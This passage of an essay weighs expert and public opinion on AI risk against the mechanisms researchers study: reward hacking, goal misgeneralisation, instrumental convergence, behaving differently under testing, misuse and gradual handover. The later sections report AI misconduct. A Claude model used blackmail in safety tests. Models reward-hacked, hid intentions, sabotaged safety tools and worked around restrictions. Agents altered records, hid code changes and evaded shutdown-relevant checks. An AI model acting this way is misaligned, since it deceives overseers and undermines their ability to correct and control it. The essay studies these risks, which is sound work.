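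Experts' views about control were also correlated with how soon they wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it built rated it 1.8. Someone who trusts the switch has less reason to delay AGI. But experts' enthusiasm or distaste for AGI could also influence how much they trust the switch, much as the affect heuristic predicts for the public.

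Field also asked experts for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk and got opposite answers. One named the belief that "AIs can be turned off if they behave badly", and another named the belief that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in films.

### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Field suggests that sceptics may simply not know the research on AI alignment, but misreports a statistic that seems to support this. At least 37% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence (the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means), and probably many more. Field writes in the abstract and discussion that only 21% had, but the detailed results show that 21% is the share who knew the concept well or knew "a fair amount" about it. About 16% knew a little, and the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it.

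Experts can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Half of the experts expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, which is a large part of what instrumental convergence means, so some of them presumably accepted the idea without recognising its name. Similarly, 43% had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", the textbook name for training a model to make as few errors as possible on a set of examples, though many of them must do this in their work.

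Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks of AI were overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. The two answers therefore share about 5% of their variation (the square of the correlation), and the other 95% must come from something else.

Even the 5% may be largely due to a handful of people. Field's seven safety researchers may well have rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else did on the five-point scale, since it is part of their job. If they did, and the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.3, this difference would produce a correlation of around −0.15 even if familiarity had no effect on the academics and engineers.

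The direction of cause is uncertain too. Reading about alignment could make people worried, but worried people are also more likely to read about alignment. Field's survey included an experiment that could have helped to separate these explanations. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned texts:

- an account of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook;
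- a warning about new technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy;
- a dramatic scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; or
- a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI, which served as the comparison.

Concern rose slightly after respondents read the texts, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing. Field takes the lack of movement as a sign that the two outlooks are robust. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment only had a good chance of detecting very large effects, of around 0.85 standard deviations. A five-minute reading would rarely change anyone's views that much, especially an expert's.

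### A tournament and a two-month argument

A better test would give sceptics weeks with the arguments instead of minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute came close to this in two projects. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, a tournament held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either specialists in threats to humanity or superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments.

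The median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months of discussion neither group had changed the other's views much.

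Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, since nobody would embarrass them by checking a forecast about 2100. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only about the distant future, and overestimated how high other people's forecasts would be. The first pattern could also arise without bias, because anyone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses people should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later. The superforecasters changed their minds no more than the specialists did, and may have favored confirming evidence just as much.

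Critics of the tournament objected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI. So in April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The table gives the median answers.

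| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Chance of AI that outthinks people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
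| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which is narrower than what p(doom) usually covers.

The institute picked sceptics who had put the chance of extinction below 1% and concerned people it expected to put it above 10%, so the first row doesn't measure how far experts in general disagree. The lack of movement is more informative. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Hardly any of the change came from one side persuading the other.

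At the end of the project, both groups could state the other side's best arguments in much the way that side would have put them, which counts against the theory that sceptics don't know the arguments. The sceptics even counted instrumental convergence among the best reasons for concern. But they had already taken part in the 2022 tournament without becoming worried, so the group probably excluded anyone whom the arguments could easily persuade. We can therefore infer little from the result about how an engineer hearing the arguments for the first time would respond.

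### The search for a deciding question

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising ones.

A crux can be important and still change little on average. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She sees a 20% chance of a development that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, must equal her present estimate (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25), because if she expected to become less worried on balance, she should be less worried already. By the same rule, a sceptic at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to their estimate ever reaching 1%.

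One of the best questions was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would have made the sceptics more worried, and its absence would have reassured the concerned. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. AI's effect on the economy and progress in many of its abilities mattered less than participants had expected.

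The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned group cared about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics asked about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. The escapes of AI agents in summer 2026 come closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023. But breaking out of a test doesn't necessarily show that an agent can survive on its own or resist being switched off.

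### What counts as evidence

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, breaks the arguments of "doomers" and "boomers" on the Lex Fridman podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Sorting the forecasters' disagreement in the same way narrows it considerably. They used the same definition of catastrophe and agreed that very capable AI was likely this century. The sceptics did not care less about human survival, since one called a 1% risk high and another thought policy should be the same whether the chance of mass death was 1% or 25%. The remaining disagreement was mainly causal, about what would happen once such AI existed, which nobody can yet observe.

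In *More Is Different for AI*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt describes two ways of thinking about AI danger. People who take what he calls the engineering approach start from existing systems and study problems that are already serious, or that are small but likely to grow. People who take the philosophy approach start by asking what an extremely advanced system would do, and they are willing to use thought experiments that no present system could act out.

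The approaches differ in what they accept as evidence, so people on each side can think the other is ignoring the obvious. Suppose a laboratory has tested a model a thousand times and it has never resisted being switched off. An engineer would count this as good evidence that the next model will behave. A philosopher might reply that the model was too weak to gain anything by resisting, so the tests are little evidence of how a much stronger one would behave.

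Steinhardt thinks that engineers rely too heavily on present systems. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he argues that increases in scale often bring qualitative changes. Researchers discussed machine learning from the 1950s, for example, but it became a leading approach only in the 1980s and 1990s. One reader objected that all of Steinhardt's examples come from engineering experience, and that he offers no case of philosophers predicting such changes better. Steinhardt answered that the engineering and philosophical approaches both have strengths, and that he would give them roughly equal weight, whereas most of his field would rely almost entirely on engineering experience.

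Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar divide among the 2023 forecasters. Concerned forecasters were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. The sceptics also started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned forecasters started from the fact that many large mammals died out after a more intelligent species arrived on their continent.

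Sceptics also argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong. If five things must go wrong and each has a 50% chance of doing so, the chance that they all do is about 3%. The concerned replied that survival requires many things to go right. If five safeguards must hold and each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that at least one fails is 41%. Both calculations are correct, and adding more steps to either would not settle the disagreement. The answer depends on whether one failure is enough for disaster and whether the steps are independent. They may not be, because a government that regulates AI badly before an accident may regulate it very well afterwards.

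### How the forecasts have fared

Some of the 172 questions from 2022 now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of them. Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI went on to achieve.

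| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The results on the other questions don't support the conclusion that the worried specialists were right about AI and that we should trust their long-range forecasts more. Across all 38 questions, specialists forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimate of existential risk. Both groups also overestimated progress in clean energy, so they didn't underestimate new technology in general.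 Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change.

The errors still weaken one argument for scepticism, which is that superforecasters have a strong track record. They earned it mostly on questions about politics over the next year or two, where it helps to assume that little will change, but that assumption made their AI forecasts worse. But AI's rapid progress doesn't show whether people will keep control of it, and the sceptics of 2023 already expected very capable AI by 2100.

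Later forecasts have also had trouble keeping up with AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, the institute's standing panel, which included 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

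Forecasters can also overestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes some benchmarks on which AI did worse that year than they expected. People who thought human-level AI would arrive before 2030 tended to predict more progress. This suggests that an expert's short-term and long-term predictions come partly from the same general view of how fast AI advances.

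### The panels of 2025 and 2026

In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how much AI would affect society by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts who answered both times moved up by 0.20 points, to 8.06, and superforecasters by 0.39, to 7.89. This closed more than half of the gap between the groups in nine months. Months of debate in 2022 did less to bring the groups together, though the question here was about AI's importance, which is less divisive than whether it will kill people.

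By then, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was slightly earlier than the experts' (2047 against 2050, in both cases assuming that most of the panel eventually agrees AGI exists). Around 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public.

They were hopeful about AI's overall effect but still expected serious accidents. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on answers from May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%. So experts who disagree about extinction may largely agree that AI will at some point do great damage.

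The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity, given slow or rapid progress up to 2030. Slow progress meant that AI would still be only a capable assistant by then, while rapid progress meant that it would match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

| Median expert's chance of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
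|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two experts could therefore answer 2% and 10% while agreeing about how dangerous each kind of AI would be. This makes speed look more important than it did in 2023, when progress in particular abilities was a weak crux. The difference is probably because the rapid scenario is much more extreme than a good score on any one test. Speed can't explain all of the disagreement, since the experts also disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would prompt governments to act in time.

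The panel's estimate of the chance of rapid progress has been harder to establish. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first reported that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance by 2030. But the question had asked panel members to predict how the panel would later judge AI's progress, and the institute revised its wording after readers pointed this out. A panel member who thinks rapid progress is unlikely might still expect a fifth of their colleagues to judge that it had happened.

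### Employers, careers and colleagues

People on each side of the debate suspect the other of holding its views for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Company researchers earn their living from AI, so they may prefer to think it is safe. In Field's survey, industry respondents were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated (3.57 versus 3.27), but so few of them answered that the difference could easily be due to chance. They were also the least likely of the three professions to call safety work a waste of time. Some company employees have made public statements likely to worry investors, including the 1,300 who signed the letter of July 2026 and Evan Hubinger, who gave his warning while working at Anthropic.

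Employers may have more influence on what experts say than on what they believe. Hinton left Google so that he could speak about the dangers, and others must have stayed and kept quiet. A survey that promises anonymity partly avoids this problem, but a public list of famous experts on each side does not.

Experts who worry about AI also have interests, since a safety researcher's salary, grants and standing depend on others taking the danger seriously. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports AI safety research, funded the institute's 2023 project, and the foundation's staff recommended many of the concerned participants. None of these studies shows that money raised or lowered anyone's estimate, and an argument can be sound even if someone is paid to make it.

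Self-selection has better support, because expert panels give very different answers depending on who is on them. The median answers from LEAP's panel, which included many economists and industry professionals, imply a roughly 15% chance that AI will cause 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. The risk specialists in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave at least a 10% chance to each of 18 separate risks, over a similar period and with a similar damage threshold. The difference could come from what the specialists had learned as well as from self-selection.

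Superforecasters are also a selected group. They qualified by doing well on short-range questions, and someone who kept predicting upheaval would seldom have qualified. Their doubts about AI could therefore reflect good judgement, a habit of discounting upheaval, or both.

Experts also learn from the people around them. One participant in the 2022 tournament admitted that, after so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent advances were hype. That fits Karger and colleagues' finding that believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts. A sceptic in the 2023 project complained that the concerned spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity". The sceptics also shared a background (nine were superforecasters) and an attachment to base rates, the frequencies of similar past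 events.

For both groups in 2023, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. People might follow their peers to avoid standing out, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take such a change as a sign that something important had come to light. Learning from peers in this way is sensible as long as they reached their conclusions separately. If nine out of ten worried colleagues became worried because the tenth did, an expert who counts them as ten separate opinions will be much too confident. The same problem arises if all ten are unworried because nine followed the tenth.

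## Whether the intuitions match the mechanisms researchers study

People can pick up a worry about AI from a film, a political party or their colleagues and still be right to have it. Judging whether they are right means comparing their fears with the ways researchers think AI could do harm.

### Right for the wrong reason

In the nineteenth century, many doctors believed that foul smells spread cholera. A family that stopped drinking from a stinking river because of this theory would have been safer, since the water was dangerous. But the same family might have drunk from a clear well contaminated with cholera. Their level of fear would have been about right, but their mistaken explanation would still have put them in danger.

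Worry about AI can rest on a mistaken idea of the danger. Suppose that Anna and Ben both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Anna fears that machines will become conscious and resent people, while Ben fears that developers will build very capable systems with slightly wrong aims and then struggle to correct them. A poll that recorded only probabilities would show them agreeing. But if scientists established that machines can't feel anything, only Anna would have reason to worry less.

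We can say that an intuition matches a mechanism when a person gives roughly the same causal explanation as researchers, changes their mind when they learn facts relevant to it, and ranks the threats in a similar order. People can meet one of these conditions without the others. A parent who worries more about scams than about rogue machines may agree with a panel of experts on the ranking without knowing how either threat would happen.

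An intuition can match the researchers' explanation and still be wrong, because the researchers may be wrong. They disagree, for example, about whether future AIs will have goals of their own.

### From a wrong aim to lost control

Developers often can't measure exactly what they want, so they reward something they can measure. A company that wants working software may reward an AI system whenever its code passes a set of tests. The system may then learn to get the reward by altering the tests. Researchers call such a reward a "misspecified objective" and call the cheating "reward hacking".

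Even a perfect reward can produce the wrong aim. For example, developers might train a robot to bring patients their medicine, using only medicine in white boxes. Bringing the medicine and bringing the white box earn the same reward, so the robot may learn either aim. More tests with white boxes would not reveal the problem, because the difference matters only when a hospital buys blue ones. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because an aim that worked in training generalises wrongly to new situations.

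A robot that fetches the wrong box is a nuisance, but its owners can switch it off and retrain it. Instrumental convergence could make this harder, because an agent with almost any aim may have a reason to avoid being switched off.

Suppose that an agent can reach three end states, A, B and C, if it stays on, and only one, D, if someone switches it off. Nobody knows what it values, so we treat every order of preference among the four states as equally likely. Each state then has a one in four chance of being its favourite, so there is a three in four chance that the agent has to stay on to get what it values most. If staying on leads to 99 end states instead of three, that chance rises to 99%.

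This calculation does not involve malice, consciousness or a fear of death. The same reasoning applies to money and computing power, which also keep more end states reachable.

The example's weak point is its assumption that the agent's values are random. Developers choose aims deliberately, and they can train a system to accept being switched off. If that training led nine systems out of ten to prefer D, only one in ten would have this reason to stay on. The agent must also be able to plan ahead and influence the switch, and it might still not resist if it would lose more than it gained. Developers still can't assume a system will accept being switched off merely because nobody made it hostile, though the arithmetic doesn't predict that it will rebel.

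Developers would normally test for such problems. But a system may behave differently when it recognises a test, which makes good results weaker evidence of what it will do after release. This can happen without any plan to deceive, if the system has learned in training that certain kinds of situations call for extra care.

### Misuse and gradual handover

Misuse doesn't require a fault in the system. A person who wants to do harm but lacks the skill or staff can use an AI instead. Making AI follow its users' instructions more faithfully doesn't help, and may make things worse unless developers also teach it to refuse some instructions.

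People can also lose control without any AI resisting them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that some accounts emphasise this "passive" loss of control, though many discussions concentrate on the "active" kind, in which AI systems undermine human control. A bank, for example, might let software recommend which loans to approve. At first its staff check every recommendation, then only the unusual ones, and finally none, because the software is usually right and rival banks are faster. After ten years nobody at the bank can judge a loan application, although every step seemed sensible at the time. If governments and armies do the same, people may end up with little say in decisions that matter to everyone.

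*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, uses a definition of "loss of human agency" that covers this kind of delegation. Only 4% of the top 100 companies reported loss of human agency as a risk.

In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, many more Americans were very concerned about declining human oversight than about AI ending the human race.

### Fear of people and fear of machines

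Even after a summer of news about escaped agents, more Americans were worried about harm by humans using AI (52%) than harm by autonomous agents (33%) when a Quinnipiac University poll made them choose in September 2026. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though this wasn't the most common worry in the poll. This is compatible with Quinnipiac's 33%, because CBS News let people express several worries, while Quinnipiac made them choose. The 33% includes only people who fear autonomous AI *more*. Someone who fears both criminals and rogue agents could belong to the majority in each poll.

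The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also put misuse slightly ahead of misalignment. They estimated that, without new safeguards, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would have a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and misalignment about 17%. But the margin of error for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15% to 27.5%, so the order could easily be reversed. Their highest estimate, 21.5%, was for "dangerous capabilities", a category that includes harm from both misuse and misaligned systems. The experts' ratings are therefore consistent with the public's order but give it little support.

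*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey for the website Clearer Thinking in which 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 dangers in October 2025. At about the same time, each member of the expert panel chose three top concerns from a list of 24 risks. The two lists use different categories, so the table pairs each danger in the survey with the closest risk on the experts' list.

| Danger rated by the public | Public rank out of 16 | Nearest risk on the experts' list | Experts who chose it |
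|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 1st | Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Concentration of power | 5th | Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Autonomous weapons | 6th | Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Superintelligence | 13th | Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

The clearest mismatch is over superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at everything. The public ranked it near the bottom, while the experts chose dangerous capabilities almost as often as disinformation. The labels may explain part of this difference, since a person can worry about AI helping to design a weapon without expecting superintelligence.

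The experts' choices were also spread so evenly that they hardly form a ranking to compare with the public's. Their answers depended on how the researchers asked. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when experts chose their top concerns, but twentieth when they rated each risk's severity.

Ceding more and more control to AI came seventh on the public's list, six places above superintelligence, which fits YouGov's finding on human oversight. But only the public's top three worries (misinformation, scams and authoritarian control) stood clearly above the bottom 12, so a different sample might have ranked many of the others differently.

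### Separate worries or one general unease

Travis M. found that people who worried more about one AI risk tended to worry more about the others. The average correlation between two worries was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in all 16. A general feeling about AI, of the kind the affect heuristic describes, would produce this pattern. If the worries came from separate causal stories, someone could easily be very worried about scams and not at all about biased decisions.

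However, a habit of choosing high or low numbers on any scale would have the same effect, and the other half of the variation could reflect more specific beliefs. For example, more conservative participants were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination caused by AI, but not about the other 14 dangers.

One experiment in the survey came close to testing whether people respond to mechanisms. In it, 200 randomly chosen participants read one sentence about each danger, and the other 203 also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence explained instrumental convergence in plain words, saying that an AI told to make as much money as possible would also gain the subgoal of preventing anyone from stopping it.

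The longer descriptions raised average concern by only 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could be due to chance. This is some evidence that people don't become much more worried when they learn how a danger works. But the result averages all 16 dangers, and most of the descriptions gave examples instead of explaining a mechanism. With about 200 people in each group, the experiment was also likely to detect an effect only if it was about 0.3 standard deviations or larger.

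### The reasons people give for dismissing the danger

People who reject a warning also have a causal story, or at least a reason. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement about extinction from AI. That year, Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with it and why. Its report *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 31% who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one reason.

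| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems are more important | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't intelligent, sentient or autonomous enough | 5.0% |
| The danger is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% |

Several people who mentioned control thought that AI does only what people program it to do. This describes modern AI poorly, because developers train it without writing down its aims. One person asked why someone couldn't just shut off the computer, a question researchers try to answer with the concept of instrumental convergence.

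Others argued that AI has no emotions and therefore no reason to take over. But the agent in the example with four outcomes has a reason to stay switched on even though it has no emotions. These sceptics share Anna's premise that a dangerous machine must have feelings, but reach the opposite conclusion.

But misunderstandings of this kind explain little of the disagreement. At most 14.4% of those who disagreed, or between 4% and 5% of the whole sample, gave reasons to do with control, capability or AI's lack of a body. Far more people thought other problems mattered more, partly because the wording of the statement led them to compare AI with nuclear war. The people who answered "not yet" may accept every step of the researchers' account but expect it to take a long time. Rethink Priorities found it striking that many of them saw no need to explain why a future danger could wait.

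Many people may believe that AI is under control without thinking to write it down. When Eom and colleagues asked Americans in October 2025 whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", 41.5% agreed, 33.3% disagreed and 25.2% did neither. The researchers had earlier described generative AI as "a tool", which may have encouraged agreement. Some people may also have meant only that a chatbot doesn't answer until someone asks it a question.

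Even taken literally, the statement is no reason to feel safe. A system with a misspecified objective does harm by doing what people told it to do, because they told it the wrong thing. Many respondents seem to have expected something like this, since most foresaw harmful unintended consequences. But 65% also agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions. At least 7% must have agreed with both statements, which is puzzling because it makes little sense to blame a machine that can only follow orders.

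The next table compares the stories one by one. The last column is a judgement based on the polls and on how films portray AI, because no survey has measured these matches directly.

| Mechanism | Researchers' story | Nearest popular story | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified objective | AI earns its reward without doing what developers meant | AI only does what people tell it | Partial, because people may assume that obedience is safe |
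| Goal misgeneralisation | An aim that worked in training goes wrong elsewhere | AI does what people programmed it to do | Poor |
| Instrumental convergence | Staying on helps an agent with almost any aim | A machine wakes up and turns on its makers | Right about resistance, often wrong about the motive |
| Different behaviour under testing | Good test results give false comfort | A machine hides its true nature | Unclear, because the polls don't ask about it |
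| Misuse | People use a capable AI to do harm | Criminals and governments use AI against people | Close |
| Gradual handover | Many sensible delegations add up to a loss of control | People let AI decide too much | Close |

People's stories best match the mechanisms researchers study when the harm resembles something they already know. Everyone has heard of fraud, and most people have argued with an organisation whose staff blamed the computer. Training isn't like anything familiar, which may be why stories about an aim that goes wrong after training match worst.

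### Is AI danger like *The Terminator*?

Many people who warn about AI dislike comparisons with *The Terminator*. The journalist Kelsey Piper argued on a podcast in 2021 that such films had damaged work on AI risk by making people picture armed robots that hate humanity. In a 2018 interview, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, complained about journalists who illustrate every article on the subject with a Terminator. The film is misleading in important ways. An AI system could do great harm without a body, through computer networks or through people who follow its advice. People who expect an angry robot might also overlook the danger from a calm, helpful system that is mistaken.

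skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes both remarks and replies that the critics have misremembered the plot. Skynet, the computer system in the films, doesn't attack out of hatred. In the first film it decides that all people are a threat to it, and in the second its operators panic and try to pull the plug, so it fights back. That is close to instrumental convergence. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is an even better example, because it turns on the crew when they discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would endanger the mission.

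skluug also thinks the denials backfire. If someone says that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes machines wiping out humanity, listeners will suspect that they have misunderstood or that the speaker is hiding something.

skluug is right about the script, which even includes a handover, since the government removes human decisions from strategic defence before anything goes wrong. But Skynet also becomes self-aware shortly before it attacks, so viewers could reasonably conclude that consciousness was the cause. The films don't explain how a system might acquire a wrong aim in training or pass its tests anyway. They also give people a fair chance in the war, whereas a much more capable AI might leave nobody able to fight.

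The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since the critics care about what audiences remember and skluug cares about what the films contain. A pollster could ask people who have seen *The Terminator* why Skynet attacks. If most said that it hates humans, the critics would be right about the film's influence, regardless of what is in the script.

Fiction may also have influenced AI systems themselves. In safety tests, a version of Anthropic's model Claude resorted to blackmail. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced this behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and said it had removed the behaviour from newer models. If that explanation is right, the blackmail is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than it first seemed, because the model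 may have been imitating familiar stories instead of working out that it needed to stay on. Such imitation would still be dangerous in a system with real power.

### What AI systems have actually done

Researchers have observed reward hacking in practice. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper in which Anthropic studied an experimental model trained on real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat for its reward. It also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do so. A misspecified objective therefore led to bad behaviour well beyond the tasks on which the model learned to cheat.

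Developers have also seen models behave differently when tested. Upstox reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 generally complied better with safety expectations when it suspected it was being evaluated. Anthropic called the effect moderate and did not think the effect masked important problems. But recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. OpenAI gives the example of a model that recognises a safety test but wrongly concludes that the test rewards obeying every instruction.

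The evidence for instrumental convergence is more ambiguous. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, reported in October 2026 that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. This fits the theory, which predicts that agents will protect good and bad goals alike. But the model did not reason this way often, and it may have picked up the idea from human writing in its training data. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* also notes evidence that models sometimes consider how their behaviour will affect later versions.

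The same month, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

*Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes between knowing what an action would cause and giving that knowledge any weight when choosing. A model might correctly explain why a workaround is harmful, yet use it after a long effort to get past an obstacle. Neither hatred nor self-preservation is needed to explain this kind of failure, and few popular stories about AI include it.

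In other cases the behaviour looked more deliberate. Anthropic published case studies in summer 2026 in which models went against a user's instructions to pursue motives of their own, such as protecting another model. Agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the belief that AI can only do what people tell it. They are also very different from the end of *The Terminator*, because none of them involves a system that people could not switch off. Developers reported most of the evidence, and much of it comes from tests they designed to provoke bad behaviour. Developers have a commercial reason to play down such problems, though some critics suspect them of exaggerating to make their products seem powerful.

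### Testing the match directly

Researchers could test whether people's worries track these mechanisms by giving them different facts and seeing which worries change. Each participant would read either one true report, chosen at random, or nothing, and then rate their worry about misuse and about loss of control. The table shows the results we should expect if people track the mechanisms and the results we should expect if they react from a general feeling about AI.

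| Report | If people track the mechanisms | If a general feeling drives worry |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent worked around a restriction | Worry about control rises | Both worries rise |
| Developers stopped a model from resorting to blackmail | Worry about control falls | Both worries fall |
| Criminals used AI to clone a voice | Worry about misuse rises | Both worries rise |
| A company built a robot with an eerily lifelike face | Neither worry changes | Both worries rise |

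The robot's face is the most useful of the four, because it is unsettling and tells people almost nothing about the danger. Researchers would need to pretest the reports to make sure the face is about as unsettling as the escaped restriction, since a dull report might not affect anyone. They should also expect some spillover among people who track the mechanisms well, who might take voice cloning as a sign that AI is becoming more capable in general and so worry slightly more about control. The size of the two changes would therefore matter more than whether the second was exactly zero.

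The researchers would need about 400 people in each group, or 2,000 altogether, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups. They should ask the questions again some weeks later to see whether any changes last.

The experiment should also ask how people think a catastrophe would happen. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) has a suitable format, although its respondents were AI models. It asked separately for the probability of an extremely bad outcome and for its most likely cause, with a choice of malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI. Anna and Ben would both choose rogue AI, so the researchers would have to add another question to tell them apart, such as whether a machine that felt nothing could still try to stop people from switching it off.

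## How worry turns into support for policy

Worry about AI affects policy only if perceived risk leads people to prefer some rule and that preference has enough salience (how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues) to make them act. A person who fears AI may still oppose regulation because they trust the government even less than the companies. Someone who wants regulation may care much more about the rent, and a person who cares about AI above everything else may never write to a politician or change their vote. Support for rules is common, even among people who aren't worried, so low salience seems to be the main obstacle.

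### What worry adds

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people online in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.28, and country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China, all above the midpoint of 4.

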